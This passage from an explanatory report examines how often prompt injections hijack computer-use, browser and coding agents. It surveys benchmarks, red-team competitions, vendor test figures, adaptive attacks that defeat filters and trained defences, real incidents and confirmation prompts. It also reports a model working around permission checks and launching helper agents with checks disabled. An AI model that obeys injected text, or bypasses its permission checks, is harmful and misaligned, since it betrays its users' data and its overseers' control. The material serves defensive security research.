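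A checking program works well when the attacker's goal is simple, such as deleting a particular file. It works less well if the attacker wanted "the latest contract" and the agent sent a summary of it. *Divide and Inject* (2026) instead uses a language model to read the record of the agent's actions and decide whether the agent was hijacked. The content doesn't have to match the attacker's request exactly, but it must relate to it, and the agent must direct it at the right target. An agent that only reads the hostile text doesn't count as hijacked.

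Model judges make mistakes, which distort the measured success rate more when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate is 40%, the measured rate is 40.6%, which makes no practical difference. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is about 1.1%, or about eleven times the true rate.

### Attempts, completed attacks and failed tasks

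In a hypothetical 100 runs of the invoice test, the agent opens the folder of contracts in 40, as the attacker wanted. In 15 of those 40 it then emails a contract to the attacker, and in the other 25 it gets lost or stops. The agent therefore attempts the attacker's task in 40% of runs and completes it in 15%. It enters every invoice correctly in 70 of the 100 runs. The other 30 are failures for the user, but the attack may not have caused them, since an agent can misread an amount even when there is no attack.

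Agents can attempt far more attacks than they complete. In WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, the agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. The researchers called this "security by incompetence". The attempt rate remains informative as agents become more capable, because it measures whether an agent accepts the attacker's instructions, not whether it can carry them out.

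A success rate also depends on whether the agent comes across the hostile text at all. If an agent opens the bad attachment in half of its runs, follows the text in 40% of those, and manages to finish the attacker's task half of the time when it tries, the attack succeeds in 10% of runs:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Many tests ensure that the agent encounters the hostile content, either by starting it there or by choosing tasks that always lead to it. This makes a test cheaper to run and its result clearer, but here it would double the measured rate from 10% to 20%.

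Researchers also have to report whether the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 software tasks, compares each model's performance with and without an injection. It also distinguishes between hostile text that is already in a file when the agent starts and hostile text that appears while it works, such as in an error message. An agent might trust the error message more because its own action produced it.

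The most dangerous outcome for the user is that the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's. The contract is in the attacker's inbox, but the user has no reason to look for a problem because the invoices are all in the accounting program.

### The desktop benchmarks of 2025

The best-known early figure comes from a study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, presented at the ACL conference in 2025. They added pop-ups to the screens of agents working in OSWorld and in VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks. On average, the agents clicked the pop-ups in 86% of cases, and their task success fell by 47%. They counted a click as a successful attack, so the 86% is closer to an attempt rate than to a rate of theft or damage. The models date from 2024, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

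VPI-Bench, from the same year, has 306 test cases on five widely used platforms, with the hostile instructions visible on the page. Attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against computer-use agents and up to 100% of the time against agents that work only in a browser. These are maximums from particular platforms, though news reports and sales material often quote such figures as averages.

OS-Harm has 150 desktop tasks, only some of which test prompt injection. The others test whether agents obey harmful requests from their own users and whether they cause damage unprompted. The most easily hijacked models followed roughly one injection in five. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed fairly well with human judgments.

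*RedTeamCUA* has 864 test cases, and most of its results come from runs in which the agent started at the hostile content. Attacks succeeded in 42.9% of cases against an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 7.6% against Operator. Agents tried to carry out the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases, so much of the protection again came from their lack of skill. In a smaller set of runs, the agent had to find the hostile text itself, and 48% of attacks succeeded against Claude 4 Opus, then a new model.

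These percentages show that visible text on an ordinary page could hijack commercial agents in a realistic copy of a desktop, and that the success rate varied greatly between products released within a few months of each other. They are not a sound basis for judging an agent of late 2026.

### Two hundred and seventy thousand attempts

Most of these benchmarks use attacks that are fixed in advance, but real attackers revise theirs. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, therefore held a public competition in which people could revise their attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI companies helped design it. The competition tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and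 also concealed it, for example by not mentioning it to the user.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so none withstood every attack. A model's developer and training methods predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

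These rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. Participants had the advantage of seeing the agent's whole conversation, which an outsider normally can't. But counting clumsy first tries and abandoned ideas lowered the rates, as did the concealment rule, which excluded attacks that worked but left the user a clue. Participants made so many attempts that even a low success rate produced thousands of working attacks.

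The organisers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against others. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models succeeded against other models in 44% to 81% of cases, while those that had worked on weak models rarely succeeded against strong ones. An attacker who doesn't know which agent a victim uses can therefore practise on the most resistant model they can get.

### Anthropic's figures for computer use

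Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the abilities and safety of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It is dated 1 September and gives detailed, separate results for coding, desktop and browser agents. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

Anthropic tests agents on the desktop with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search, training and ideas from human experts. It had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and had already practised on those scenarios. The results below are for models without Anthropic's probes, filters that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before acting.

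| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 4.86% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5, with thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |

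The first row represents two successes in 2,800 attempts. Seven months earlier, on a comparable test, 17.8% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, according to VentureBeat. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, gives a rate of about 0.4% for Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April 2026. On Anthropic's own tests, then, the success rate of a single attack on a desktop agent has fallen from about one in six to almost zero.

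Two of the 14 scenarios (14%) had a weak point. If the 14 were a random sample of desktop tasks, the true share with a weak point could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. They aren't a random sample, so even that range may be too narrow.

The strength of the attacker matters just as much. In the same card's coding tests, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with thinking. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model on the same 40 scenarios. The rate for Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. Anthropic considers the new test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker trained on the scenarios it was scored on. But the older version had the same advantage, and its rate against Opus 5 would have reassured most readers. The card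 reports no desktop tests with a similarly strengthened attacker, so the 0.07% may reflect a very resistant model, a weak attacker or both.

The model named in the table doesn't always answer the requests itself. When a separate filter suspects hacking or dangerous biology, Anthropic passes the request to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 10% of Fable 5.1's requests in the desktop test, and one of the two successful attacks was against the older model. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack was against the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the model may have faced milder attacks.

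### Figures for browsers and from OpenAI

Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 environments, with 10 attempts in each. People wrote the attacks while testing them on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, spread over 10 environments, and none succeeded with the company's full protections. Anthropic tested the version without safeguards only for comparison and never provides it to customers. It checked each successful attack by hand and rated all of the scenarios involved as low in severity.

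Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. With no successes in 110 independent cases, it could still be as high as about 2.7%. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 might have solved browser injection, after Anthropic measured a rate of zero across 129 scenarios. In the September test, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against the same model without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, in discussing its alignment tests, that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

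OpenAI reports its results as averages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for indirect attacks on the three sizes of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure OpenAI published in October that corresponds to a success rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. If the tests were the same, about a quarter fewer attacks succeeded against the newer Sol model.

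Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, almost never worked in either generation. They succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% of the time against GPT-6 Sol, far less often than attacks that used text from outsiders.

As TechRepublic notes, the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. They also combine attempts made through emails, web pages, files, code repositories and tool output, so they don't separately measure attacks on agents that read a screen.

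### An outside ranking

The same test can be run on models from several companies by someone who makes none of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* does this for long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending a strategy. PromptArmor, a security company, inserts attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found, with goals that include stealing data and holding files to ransom. The newest models did best:

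| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The percentages are all consistent with 210 test runs per model, which would mean five successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%) and 21 against Fable 5.2 (10.0%). The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap too much to rank one above the other. The gap between these models and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

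PromptArmor sells security services and presents its benchmark as the only known one with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, so it has a commercial reason to want high rates. It also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, which may not suit them equally. Its table is still a useful check on the developers' own results, because it reports a 10% attack success rate against the current Claude, while Anthropic's tests of the previous version mostly found rates near zero.

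### Why the percentages don't line up

Gray Swan built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from its competitions, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate is 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most are between 24% and 53%. But PromptArmor's ranking puts Google first and OpenAI ahead of Claude.

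Both results can be correct because the Google models are from different generations and the attacks have different origins. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models in their public versions, with whatever protections those include. The Claude models had no filters specific to prompt injection, but they had the filters that pass suspicious requests to an older model.

Participants in the competitions tailored their attacks to the models being tested, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in the competitions. Anthropic now leaves out the models that participants attacked, which makes the comparison fairer but removes some of the older results.

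A model's score can change because the test has changed, even if the test keeps the same name. At the launch of Opus 5, its attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, and Fable 5's was 2.8%, The Decoder reported. In the September card, the figures were 4.8% and 6.5%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun to include answers from the older fallback models, so the increase does not by itself show that either model became easier to hijack.

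Fable 5.1's overall figure of 1.0% also understates the rate for computer-use agents. It combines 0.0% for agents that call tools, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for agents that operate a graphical interface.

Gray Swan found that earlier tests of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had let the models think, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in September. For Opus 5 on the desktop, turning thinking off raised the attack success rate from 0.18% to 3.57%.

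### What a hundred attempts can do

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success.

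Measured results don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten, which is close to the measured rate, but more than 99% after a hundred. In the test of Claude Opus 4.6, Shade took 200 attempts to reach a success rate of 79%, while eight independent attempts at 17.8% each would have been enough.

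The reason is that a model's weak points aren't spread evenly. If an attack works half the time in two of 100 scenarios and never in the other 98, its average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in only those two, or 2% of scenarios. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working in every scenario, the figure would be about 63%. For a given average success rate, differences between scenarios can only reduce the benefit of repeating an attack.

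In Anthropic's desktop results, the successful attacks were concentrated in some of the scenarios. Shade succeeded in 2.50% of attempts against Fable 5. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken essentially all 14 scenarios, but Shade broke six. Sonnet 5 without thinking had the highest attack success rate in Anthropic's table, 4.86%, yet in half of its scenarios none of the 200 attempts succeeded. All five successful attacks against Opus 5 with thinking were in a single scenario.

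This is good news for users whose tasks resemble the scenarios in which no attack succeeded, but they have no way to know whether theirs do. For users whose tasks resemble the vulnerable scenarios, the average greatly understates the risk. In the invented example, someone with one of the two weak setups faces a 50% chance that a single attack succeeds and a 75% chance that at least one of two does.

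Repeated attacks can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because it treats the hundredth attempt as no better than the first, while attackers learn from failure. A person who can see why an attack failed will usually improve it, as Shade's stronger version improved on the older one. Anthropic points out that real attackers normally don't know the details of the victim's setup and risk detection each time they try. That is true of attempts on the victim, but an attacker can subscribe to the same agent and practise at home, where failure has no consequences and nobody is watching, so the first message the victim's agent reads may already have been revised many times.

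Attackers can also try an attack on many people instead of many times on one person. Anthropic's card gives the example of sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the email would hijack one agent on average, and if the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. The results probably aren't independent, because all of the agents may run the same model and read the same words. The email could therefore fail on every agent or hijack a large share of them at once.

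### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers have repeatedly hijacked agents that people could buy or download. Within days of the release of Claude's computer use feature in October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed on his own machine that a web page could get Claude to download and run a program that gave his server control of the machine. Brave also hijacked Comet in demonstrations, and Microsoft researchers hijacked Operator in tests.

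NVIDIA's security researchers described a related attack in October 2025. They planted material in a public code repository and got a coding agent to run an attacker's program on a developer's computer. The agent worked through a terminal rather than by clicking, but like a desktop agent, it had its user's permissions.

The best-known case in office software is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. As Cross notes, it could have leaked a company's data without the user doing anything. The attacker only had to send an email that Copilot would later read. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

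In a demonstration, the researcher attacks their own account rather than a victim's, chooses the task, and can repeat the attempt until it works. A successful demonstration proves that the attack can work against a real product with its protections in place, which a benchmark on a model without those protections can't do. It doesn't give a success rate, because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts.

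### Hostile text on live pages

Public documents and websites already contain text meant to influence AI systems. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling any AI reviewer to praise the work. Scientists had added the instructions to get an easier review, though some defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that it had found injected instructions on live websites. Those on one page were meant to get an automated advertising check to approve a scam. Google's security team searched an archive of public web pages and reported in April that much of what it found was harmless, including pranks, attempts to improve how a site appeared in AI summaries, and notes meant to keep AI systems away. Some pages contained instructions meant to steal data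 or cause damage, but most of those attempts were crude.

These searches count pages with hostile instructions, not successful attacks. An agent that could follow the instructions may never have opened the page. The searches also cover only public pages, while an attacker who wants someone's mail is more likely to send an email or share a document. A search for typical injected commands will also tend to miss text written to look like a normal part of the task, which OpenAI considers the most effective kind.

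### Attacks with victims

The clearest case of real damage came in February 2026, when somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding agent. The Cline project used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit, and a researcher had shown shortly before that text in a report could redirect the agent. The attacker apparently used that weakness to get the credentials for publishing Cline. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. It installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on their computers. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was much smaller than the same access could have caused.

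In August 2025, attackers slipped malware into Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. The malware looked for AI coding agents on victims' computers and prompted them to search the disk for passwords and keys. Thousands of secrets leaked. As in Wardle's demonstrations on Muse and ChatGPT, the agents got their commands from malware, not from reading a stranger's page.

Neither case involved an agent that operates a desktop by clicking. There is no well-documented public case of a criminal using on-screen text to hijack such an agent and steal from its user.

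Part of the explanation may be that the attacks are still rare. Agents that control a personal desktop became widely available only in 2026, and criminals have cheaper methods that work, such as infostealers and ordinary phishing. If injection were a common way to empty bank accounts, banks and police would probably have noticed the losses, even without knowing the cause.

But the lack of reports is weak evidence that quieter thefts are rare. Victims may find no sign of a hijack, as in the invoice case, and the competition alone produced 8,648 attacks that met its test of concealment. Developers hold many of the agents' records and can see attempts that users can't, but they publish test results far more often than counts of real incidents. Nobody can calculate a success rate for real use without knowing how many hostile messages agents read and how many they obey.

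## Can the model learn to ignore injected instructions, and do filters and confirmations help?

Developers try to stop injections by training the model to give less weight to text it reads, by putting filters around the model, and by asking the user to confirm risky steps. None of these changes the agent's permissions, so an attack that gets past them can do as much damage as before.

### Ranking instructions by source

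In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that a model should rank its sources of instructions, an idea they called the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's current version, system instructions come first, then the app developer's, then the user's. Text returned by tools comes last, and for a computer-use agent that includes anything in a screenshot.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. B₀ is the set of all responses the model could give, and Cᵢ is the set that source i allows. The model works down the ranking and keeps the responses that both the higher sources and the next one allow. If there are none, it ignores the lower source:

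Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this set has any members, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the user has told the agent never to send files outside the company, and an invoice contains a request to email a contract to an outsider. The agent can't obey both, so it should ignore the request in the invoice. But if the user only asked the agent to file the invoices, the two requests don't strictly conflict, because the agent could file the invoices and also send the contract. The agent then has to infer that the user wouldn't want the contract sent.

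OpenAI teaches the ranking through reinforcement learning. Each exercise contains a simple instruction from a high-ranking source, such as to keep a PIN secret, and a conflicting message from a lower-ranking one. A second model writes the conflicting message, tries it on the model in training and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. A short program then checks whether the model in training obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. The exercises are easy apart from the conflict, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong source.

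A model could also score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests written to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model resisted slightly more attacks (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its helpfulness on safety-sensitive questions fell from 77% to 61%.

They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model, this way. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

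Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bonus for success, and let them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. When a second copy of the model checked each response, they succeeded on 7.1%.

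This is a large improvement, though the tasks were all in text and of the same kinds the model had trained on. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished model. The attacker's success rate began low and kept climbing, though more slowly when the second copy was checking responses. The finished model's own training also made it slightly worse at ordinary conversation, lowering its win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%.

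Anthropic uses reinforcement learning too. It puts injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they look urgent or official.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can still fail. It may miss an instruction, misjudge which one has priority, or reason correctly but give the wrong response. Misjudging priority is a particular danger on a screen, where nothing reliably marks who wrote each piece of text. Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of text more by its style than by its label. If a model mistakes a stranger's text for the user's, training it to rank instructions strictly by source makes it more likely to obey the stranger.

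Deceptive interfaces are a problem for the same training, because a false "Continue" button doesn't contradict anything the user said.

### Filters on both sides of the model

A filter is usually a separate, smaller program that decides whether something looks like an attack. It can check what the agent reads, what the agent is about to do, or both. Anthropic does both in auto mode, now the default permission mode in Claude Code. Probes check what the agent reads, and another classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both.

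The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's tests, with and without filters. The browser row dates from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The other rows date from September 2026, and the only filters used in them were the probes.

| Test | Model | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Desktop | Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% |
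| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 4.86% | 1.04% |
| Desktop | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% |

Some filters are much better than others. Anthropic's original browser filters reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk".

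On the desktop, the benefit has been less consistent. VentureBeat reported that safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded too rarely to tell whether the probes help.

In the stronger coding test, the probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by four-fifths. That would stop many attackers who try once. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, and still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes barely helped Sonnet 5 with thinking turned off, perhaps because they rarely detect the kind of attack that worked on it.

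Anthropic's best results come from auto mode in the browser. Without safeguards, 6.04% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5. With auto mode, one in 1,100 did, and none succeeded against the three other models tested. However, these attacks were reused from Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had revised them to get past auto mode, so the near-zero rates don't show what a determined attacker could do.

### Attackers who study the defence

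Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, can defeat defences that look strong. The main evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

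For each defence, the researchers proposed an attack, tested it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Programs did much of this work, and more than 500 people took part in a separate competition. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

Training and filters both did badly. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attacks 96%. Three of the four injection detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text held the success rate of fixed attacks to as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

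Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as an office rule or a necessary step in the user's task, and contained nothing obviously malicious. A detector that flagged all such text would also flag a lot of legitimate office writing.

These tests were deliberately harsh. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally couldn't. The tests used text and tool calls, not screens. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a low success rate for fixed attacks as evidence of security.

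*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a similar test for agents that work from screenshots, using pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, and its button led to a page or file controlled by the attacker. The destination was in the page's code, so a filter that received only the screenshot couldn't check it. An attack counted as successful if the agent typed something on the fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested the file.

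Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 92.0% of 540 runs. Another model then revised the pop-ups for each defence, using a description of how the defence worked and feedback from up to ten trials:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Checks the screenshot's visual complexity and wording | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Gives the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 36.9% | 69.8% |
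| DeAction | Compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| WARD-2B | Uses a trained model to classify the page | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard had the best result against fixed attacks, but nearly all of its alarms came from its check on visual complexity, so it was reacting to how plain the pages looked rather than to the deception.

The agent in these tests ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and almost every attack on it succeeded. A leading commercial model would probably do better. But the revised pages also worked on agents built on two other open models, with average success rates of 92.2% and 83.9%, so an attacker didn't need access to the target agent.

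Developers have changed their methods since *The Attacker Moves Second*. Earlier research on image recognition found that training gave meaningful protection only when developers created new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's training does this, and Nasr co-wrote *IH-Challenge*. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* in its system card as a warning against fixed tests. It also now uses the stronger coding attacker as its main coding benchmark, although its models do much worse against it.

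The companies don't claim to have solved the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### One real attack in 52 alarms

Even a detector that catches nearly every attack can be hard to use, because an agent sees far more harmless screens than hostile ones. Take an invented case in which agents read 1,000,000 screens and 100 of them are hostile. The detector catches 99% of the hostile screens and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

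real attacks flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

share of alarms that are real: 99 / 5,099 ≈ 1.9%

About one alarm in 52 is real. Catching every attack would hardly change this, since it would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about 0.01% of harmless screens, a fiftieth of the rate in the example.

Long tasks make false alarms more noticeable. If the detector had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each screen and its errors were independent, a harmless task of 100 screens would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). But the errors probably cluster, so one user's accounting program might set off the detector every day while another user never sees an alarm.

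Better detection can bring more false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the attacks' success rate against the screenshot agent fell from 91.5% to zero, but false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. For an agent that also read the page's code, false alarms rose to 76.7%.

These rates apply only to pages with pop-ups. If one screen in a hundred had a harmless pop-up and the detector made no other errors, it would flag about 0.4% of harmless screens, close to the rate in the invented case. The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the 91.5% it is compared with comes from the fixed attacks. An attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might get through again.

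How much a false alarm disrupts the task depends on how the system responds. If every alarm stopped the task, a long job would be almost impossible to finish. Anthropic's browser filters instead adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an injection. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it leaves part of the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. The harness could also ask the user whether to continue, and in the invented case the user would be right to continue 51 times out of 52.

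### When the user has to approve

When an action needs confirmation, the harness holds it until the user accepts or rejects it. This leaves the decision to the user, who knows what they originally asked for.

OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, released in August 2026, works this way. MacRumors (2026) reported that sending a message requires the user's approval by default. The user sees the message and its recipients before approving. The user can also choose to always allow sending in a particular conversation. In a statement quoted by The Daily Wire, OpenAI warns that this standing approval "removes your final chance to review a message".

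The confirmation prompt may also fail to appear when the user hasn't turned it off. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac* mentions a known issue in which tasks with full access may not show the prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* criticises OpenAI for documenting this fault instead of fixing it. A hijacked agent could do the most damage in tasks with full access.

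For other connected apps, OpenAI doesn't offer standing approval to members of workspaces managed by their employer, or for actions that need extra safety review. OpenAI says that in some products, ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action instead of asking the user to approve it. A refusal works even if the user isn't paying attention, but it may also block an action the user wants.

People often approve prompts without reading them. In a 2012 study of Android, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. The following year, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users continued past 70% of those about a site's security certificate, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. People may be more likely to heed warnings that are rare and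 name a specific danger.

Agents ask for permission more often than app installers do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users approved them unread. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to study the next one, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Auto mode is partly a response to this problem and uses a classifier to make many of the decisions that the user used to make. The classifier isn't subject to approval fatigue, but attackers can practise getting past it.

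Even a user who reads a confirmation prompt carefully may approve a harmful action. In the hostile invoice case, suppose the attacker's text presents sending the contract as part of checking the invoice, and the agent accepts this. Many steps later, the harness asks the user to approve an email, with the contract attached, to what looks like the supplier's accounts department. The prompt shows the recipient and attachment accurately, but not that the idea of sending the contract came from the invoice. If the agent adds a reason, it repeats the attacker's false explanation in its own words, and the user may well find it plausible.

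The misleading text can also come from a different app than the one that asks for approval. Apps in ChatGPT share one conversation. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) found in *Confused ChatGPT* that an injection from one app can stay in that conversation and take effect when the user later calls on another app. Any confirmation that then appears is for an app the user trusts and has just chosen to use.

Confirmations work best when the user can tell from the action itself that it is harmful, such as a payment to an unknown person or the deletion of a folder they need. They work badly against the pop-ups Zhang and colleagues tested, because a user asked to approve the click would see the same ordinary button as the agent.

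The protection a confirmation gives also depends on whether the model or a fixed rule decides when to ask for one. If the model decides, an attacker can prevent the confirmation by convincing the model that a step is routine. A fixed rule in the harness is harder to get around by persuasion, though a model may still find a way past it. Anthropic's monitoring caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks or started helper agents with the checks disabled. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

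A more useful confirmation prompt would show the user which document led to the action. A user who saw that a supplier's invoice had led the agent to try to send a contract would have good reason to refuse. But the harness can't reliably supply that information, and the attack may have influenced any explanation the model gives.

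## Can limits outside the model contain a hijacked agent?

A limit outside the model can stop a hijacked agent even when training, filters and confirmation prompts have all failed, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing anything wrong. In the hostile invoice case, such a limit can still stop an agent that has taken the attacker's text as part of its task and is about to look for a contract to email. But the limit also applies when the agent is doing what the user wants, so every limit makes the agent less useful.

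### A separate machine

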